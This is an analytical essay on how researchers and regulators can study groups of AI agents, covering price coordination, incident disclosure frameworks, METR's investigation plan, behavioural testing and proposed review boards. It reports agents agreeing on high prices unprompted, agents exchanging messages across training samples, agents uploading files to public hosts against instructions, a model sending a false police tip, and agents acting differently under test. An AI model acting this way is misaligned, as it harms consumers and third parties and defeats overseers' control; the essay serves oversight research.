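Both the academic experiments and the petrol data indicate that competition can weaken when software sets rival sellers' prices. No single flaw in the table explains both results, since a phrase in a prompt could not have raised petrol margins in 2018, and a change of ownership could not have affected a simulated firm. Anthropic's private-channel result adds a clear case of agents agreeing on prices without being told to. The matching public prices it also reports are weaker evidence because the company gives no price levels for the version that produced them.

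The difference in speed probably comes from the software. A language model has been trained on text about price wars before it makes its first sale, while the petrol stations' programs may have had to discover them by trial and error.

A deeper disagreement concerns why prices rise. Fish and colleagues found that their agents expressed concern about price wars. The law firm Linklaters describes a 2025 pricing game in which agents punished a rival's price cut with steep cuts of their own and later returned to high prices. In both cases, a threat seems to keep prices up. But the blog post *More on algorithmic culture* quotes the abstract of a theoretical paper that shows prices can approach the monopoly level without any threat.

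The result concerns "no-regret" algorithms. Let p_t be a seller's price in round t, q_t its rival's price, and π the seller's profit. After T rounds, the seller's average regret is

(1/T) × [max_p Σ_t π(p, q_t) − Σ_t π(p_t, q_t)]

A seller's regret is how much more it would have earned per round with the best single fixed price. An algorithm has no regret if this amount shrinks to zero or below as the number of rounds, T, grows. If one seller adopts any such algorithm and a second seller then chooses a roughly profit-maximizing strategy against it, prices end up close to monopoly levels. This holds even if the second seller draws its prices from a fixed distribution, which can't contain a threat because it never responds to the first seller. In effect, the second seller picks a pattern of prices that makes a high price the first seller's best response.

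High margins at petrol stations therefore don't show whether the programs punished price cuts. This matters legally because, as Linklaters points out, parallel pricing without an agreement is not in itself unlawful. The economist Mallesh Pai told Quanta Magazine (*The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices*, 2025) that regulators can hardly object to prices that just feel wrong if they can't point to a threat or an agreement.

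The three bodies of evidence bear on different parts of the claim, so it would be wrong to multiply them as in the example of the two investigators. The experiments show that language-model agents can keep prices high without an instruction to collude, but not that they do so in real markets. The petrol study covers a real market, but the software may have had instructions to avoid price wars, and there is no reason to think it was a language model. Together, the evidence strongly supports the general claim that pricing software can weaken competition without an explicit agreement between sellers. It does not establish whether language-model agents are now raising prices for real customers. To find out, researchers would need to know which sellers use these agents, when they started and what instructions they gave.

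### Estimating what nobody has found

Two incomplete searches can also help researchers estimate how much both missed. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back. If half of a second catch has marks, the first catch probably included about half of the fish in the lake.

The same reasoning applies to websites that agents have used. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one team finds 10 sites, another finds 14, and 7 sites are on both lists. The second team found 70% of the first team's sites. If it also found 70% of all sites, its 14 sites imply a total of

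N = (10 × 14) / 7 = 20

The teams have found 17 different sites between them (10 + 14 − 7), so about three are still missing. This estimate is rough because the numbers are small. The standard 95% interval for the total number of sites runs from 17 to 35. If there were 35 sites, two random searches of this size would still share seven or more about 3% of the time.

The formula assumes that a site on one team's list is no more likely than any other to be on the second team's list. This fails if both teams use the same clues. Suppose there are 40 sites, but the agents used their known names and phrases on only 20 of them. Two teams that search for those names and phrases can't find the other 20. If they find 10 and 14 of the 20 sites they can find, their lists should share about 10 × 14 / 20 = 7 sites. The formula then gives 20 again, which is the number of sites with the clues but only half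 the true total.

Axios reported that after the discovery of the German wiki, the first volunteer to find more sites used the original team's clues. A large overlap between lists compiled from the same clues would be weak evidence that the search was nearly complete.

Teams can also cause the opposite error by dividing up the work. If volunteers on a shared server skip sites that others have already reported, their lists will overlap too little. With an overlap of two instead of seven, the formula gives 70 sites.

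A better design would combine searches that depend on different clues. One team could look for known phrases while website hosts checked their logs for sudden bursts of edits to nearly inactive sites from cloud servers. A third search would help reveal shared bias, because two searches that share a bias should give a different estimate from a pair that does not. METR's message tracing used similar logic and worked well because the message board and the transcripts were separate records.

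### Why an agent misbehaved

Even a complete list of incidents would not show what the agents were trying to do. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that a bad action alone doesn't prove that a model is misaligned, since it may have acted for benign reasons. When researchers have looked closely at worrying behaviour, they have mostly found benign explanations. The post calls this kind of investigation "model forensics".

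In July 2026, METR proposed a detailed plan for such work. Companies would log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least closely reviewing the investigation. The aim is to learn the agents' propensities, meaning what they tend to do across many situations. According to The Decoder, investigators would ask which safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning changed during the incident, whether copies colluded, and whether the agents would have done something worse under other conditions. They would also ask whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, whether it had appeared suddenly, and whether the company's planned remedies would address the cause.

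METR wants investigators to be able to do four things:

- run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations
- read complete transcripts, or use the original environments to reconstruct what happened
- interview staff
- run AI classifiers over the training data to count how often similar incidents occurred there

In an ablation test, researchers retrain a model without part of the original data and see whether the behaviour disappears. This would be much better evidence about causes than a classifier's count, because a behaviour can be common in training without training having caused it.

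Reproducing the behaviour is harder with a group than with one agent. To be 95% confident that a behaviour occurs in fewer than 5% of runs, investigators need 59 runs in which it doesn't appear (0.95⁵⁹ is about 0.048). That is easy for a single agent, but each run of a group requires the whole group, because agents in contact with each other count as one sample. OpenAI's ExploitGym round had tens of thousands of agents, so 59 repeats would require millions of agent runs. Smaller groups would require fewer agent runs, but group size can change the outcome, as it did in the naming-game experiments. Investigators will therefore probably have to rely on logs for questions about the whole group and use reruns to test how single agents respond to particular messages.

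The main objection to METR's plan is that it would expose a company's most valuable secrets, its unreleased models and training data. Investigators could carry out most of the plan without exposing these by working on the company's own machines and taking away only counts and conclusions. Company staff could run an ablation designed by outsiders, perhaps on a smaller model. But a result from a smaller model might not hold for the original, and retraining a large one could cost more than a company would volunteer to spend.

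Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) proposes placing outside evaluators inside companies permanently, with the same access as employees. It argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because its causes arose much earlier in development. That is a strong argument for earlier access. Apollo Research is less well placed to judge whether embedded evaluators would remain independent, because it has been taking steps to become an embedded evaluator itself.

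A company that gives evaluators wider access can still control what they publish. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review and to redact any part of it. The company redacted nothing, and METR kept its conclusions. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report. They expect different terms in future because Anthropic has announced a new policy on independent evaluators that describes more access to information than they had.

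### Tests that change the situation

Researchers can study propensities before an incident occurs. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*, argue that evaluators focus too much on whether agents succeed and too little on how. Two customer-service agents may both earn a "satisfied" rating, one by solving the customer's problem and the other by refunding everyone immediately. To tell them apart, a tester could vary the difficulty of the complaint. If an agent's conversations are equally long for easy and hard complaints, it is probably following a script.

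They state the problem formally. Let M be a measure of success, and let φ be the property of interest, such as an agent's strategy. If agents A and B have strategies π_A and π_B with

M(π_A) = M(π_B) but φ(π_A) ≠ φ(π_B)

then M does not identify φ. A behavioural test adds a measure B, based on what the agents do along the way, that takes different values whenever φ does.

In price coordination, for example, two agents may charge the same high price, one because it fears retaliation and the other because it misjudges demand. The average price, M, is the same for both. A tester could cut a third seller's price for one round and watch the response. An agent that slashes its price and later returns to the old level is behaving as in the game Linklaters describes, while one that never reacts is not punishing anyone. But because of the no-regret result, the absence of punishment would not prove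 that prices were competitive.

These tests need less access than METR's plan. A researcher must be able to run the agent, change its surroundings and record every action. In earlier work, Cherep and others placed software between a shopping agent and a website to change prices, ratings and other cues before the agent saw them. Leading agents were far more sensitive to all of these cues than people were. Outsiders can use this method on closed products because it changes only the web page.

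Cherep and colleagues answer the objection that only outcomes matter by arguing that an agent's process is often the best guide to its outcomes once conditions change. This is convincing for agents that will meet untested situations. It is harder to answer the objections that agents may behave differently when they recognise a test and that testers will vary only what they have thought of. Cherep and colleagues accept, from animal research, that failing to find an ability doesn't prove its absence. A behavioural test can therefore reveal a problem but can't show that there is none.

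Results can also depend on how the prompt is worded. A large study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that stronger incentives led models to break rules more often on average, but clarifying or changing the instructions had an effect of similar size. The institute concludes that earlier examples of bad behaviour partly reflect genuine misalignment. Given the effect of instructions, testers need to try several wordings before they attribute a result to the model.

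For groups, the proposal is more a research agenda than a ready method. Cherep and colleagues say that the field lacks frameworks for describing how agents behave when each adapts to the others, and the number of combinations grows quickly with group size. Ten agents that can each have one of two prompts give 1,024 possible groups (2¹⁰), so researchers would have to test a random sample.

### Incident reports

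Researchers cannot use behavioural tests or investigations to study an incident that nobody outside the company knows about. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes the disclosure framework that OpenAI published on 16 September. Any employee may report a suspected case, which the safety and alignment teams then assign to one of three tracks. OpenAI says it will publish cases within six business days if they are ready for disclosure and within 12 if they need a minor investigation. Complex cases, usually those that involve other organisations, take longer. Employees who want to disclose an incident but are overruled can appeal to senior leaders.

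Two of the six incidents that OpenAI disclosed that day involved groups of agents. In one, models in separate training samples used an internal software repository to exchange requests and answers. In the other, collaborating agents uploaded a workbook to public hosting services so that other agents could fetch it, although their instructions allowed only local files. Outsiders could hardly have discovered the first case and might have found the second only by chance.

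The deadlines don't cover the whole delay between an incident and its report, because they apply only to cases that someone has already noticed and sorted. OpenAI says the six reports cover behaviour it observed in the previous six months, but Fried and Sabin date the earliest incident to the previous October. The company may have found the older cases late. OpenAI also decides what counts as an incident, and security or legal obligations can delay the details.

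In July, an Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) says that Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. A rule that counted only the days after detection would miss most of this delay. Reports should therefore include the dates of the event, its detection and its disclosure, so that outsiders can see whether a company was slow to detect an incident or to disclose it.

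The legal position in early December 2026 is a mixture of duties, requests and bills:

| Measure | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Law | Serious incidents with the most powerful general-purpose models |
| White House demand for immediate disclosure | Announced in October; officials are to design the process | Incidents involving developers' models |
| Practices from three US agencies | Published in October; voluntary | Incidents and near-misses during training and testing |
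| House bill on frontier developers | Introduced on 25 June | Dangerous capabilities of models |
| Bill for a cyber and AI review board | Reported in November | Reviews of incidents |

The EU has the firmest rules, but they fit unreleased models and groups of agents poorly. The accompanying code of practice sets reporting deadlines from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health or property. OpenAI reported the German wiki even though, as The Next Web noted, it fits none of the code's categories neatly. The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received the report but would not say when, according to Fortune (2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell whether OpenAI reported promptly, and researchers can't analyse the report because it is confidential.

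Fortune reports that, as of September, no US law required OpenAI to disclose such incidents. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, wants legislators to expand existing laws so that the public learns of the next incident, whichever company causes it. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes a bill about dangerous capabilities. A company can report such capabilities without revealing what its agents have done.

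The voluntary practices come from the US standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency. They include the most useful definition so far of a control incident, which occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise its operator's limits or oversight, even if nobody outside the company is affected. A near-miss is an event that creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. The practices recommend that companies keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what the agents did, analyse the root cause and strengthen their controls before they restart a system.

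Hoefer notes that the definition excludes actions directed by an adversary, for example through prompt injection. That exclusion makes sense for one agent but is unclear for a swarm. If one agent persuades 50 others to break a rule, the message each one receives may look much like prompt injection, even though no person was attacking. The definition also centres on individual agents' actions, but some harmful group patterns, such as matching high prices, can occur without any agent breaking its operator's limits. A form for reporting group incidents should at least record how many agents ran, which models and instructions they shared, and how they could communicate.

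The main objection to mandatory reports is legal risk. An honest report may reveal when engineers knew of a fault and which safeguards failed, and plaintiffs and prosecutors would want that information. Companies would therefore have a reason to write vague reports or avoid looking for incidents. Legislators could keep the reports out of court but leave the underlying logs available as evidence, so that companies could report candidly without being shielded from the consequences of misconduct. This seems a good compromise for near-misses, but it will be more controversial when someone has been harmed.

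### Investigators on the model of air accidents

Aviation already investigates what caused an accident separately from deciding who is to blame. The US National Transportation Safety Board can demand records and interview witnesses, but it recommends changes rather than punishing anyone, and courts cannot admit its accident reports as evidence in suits for damages. A similar body for AI would need the power to secure logs before a company deletes them, question staff, and make the company run the models involved.

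Such a body could answer the questions that OpenAI kept out of METR's investigation, including why staff let the tests continue. It could also combine records from several companies, which would help most when agents from different companies interact.

Congress has begun to consider a similar idea. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a November proposal from members of both parties to create the board and set safeguards for the government's own AI agents. The board's value to researchers would depend largely on whether it could compel companies to hand over records. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, wrote to Senate leaders that voluntary transparency reveals only what companies allow. They asked for mandatory, independent audits of AI models,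 which would complement a review board because audits can take place before an incident.

The comparison with aviation is loose. A plane crash is visible, rare and usually limited to one machine, and engineers understand how that machine was designed. Agent incidents can be invisible from outside, and nobody fully understands the models. A board can't investigate incidents it never hears about, which is a reason to combine investigators with mandatory reports. The limited understanding of the models makes final explanations less likely, but a board could still establish who knew what and when, as METR's team did in six days. Finding independent staff is a more practical difficulty, because most people with the necessary skills work for AI companies or depend on their goodwill. The board could borrow company experts for technical questions, as air-accident investigators do with manufacturers,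 and have its own staff draw the conclusions.

### A legal right to data

Incident reports and investigations focus on failures. To establish a baseline, researchers also need data on groups of agents that behaved normally, which no company has a duty to report.

The closest existing model is Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act. It lets researchers vetted by a regulator study risks to society using data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It would not cover a small forum for agents, and it was not written for an AI company's internal tests. A version for agents could cover platforms where many agents interact and companies that run their own large swarms.

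Researchers would benefit most from fairly routine facts. On Moltbook, a list of which accounts shared a model, a checklist or an owner would help them distinguish common causes from influence between accounts. In the petrol study, economists had to guess when stations adopted the software from sudden changes in pricing, and the actual dates would have made this unnecessary. Adoption dates and instructions for today's language-model sellers would let researchers make the same comparison between markets where one seller uses an agent and markets where all of them do.

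Privacy is the main objection. Researchers could address much of it by working inside the platform's systems and exporting only totals, or by starting with model names, timings and links between agents and requesting message text only for a sample. Even timings can identify a person if few agents are active, so a regulator would have to check what leaves the system. Sellers would also object that their pricing instructions are trade secrets. A regulator could collect those instructions in confidence and let approved researchers compare them with prices. The researchers could then report any instruction that sellers had in common without showing competitors each seller's full instructions.
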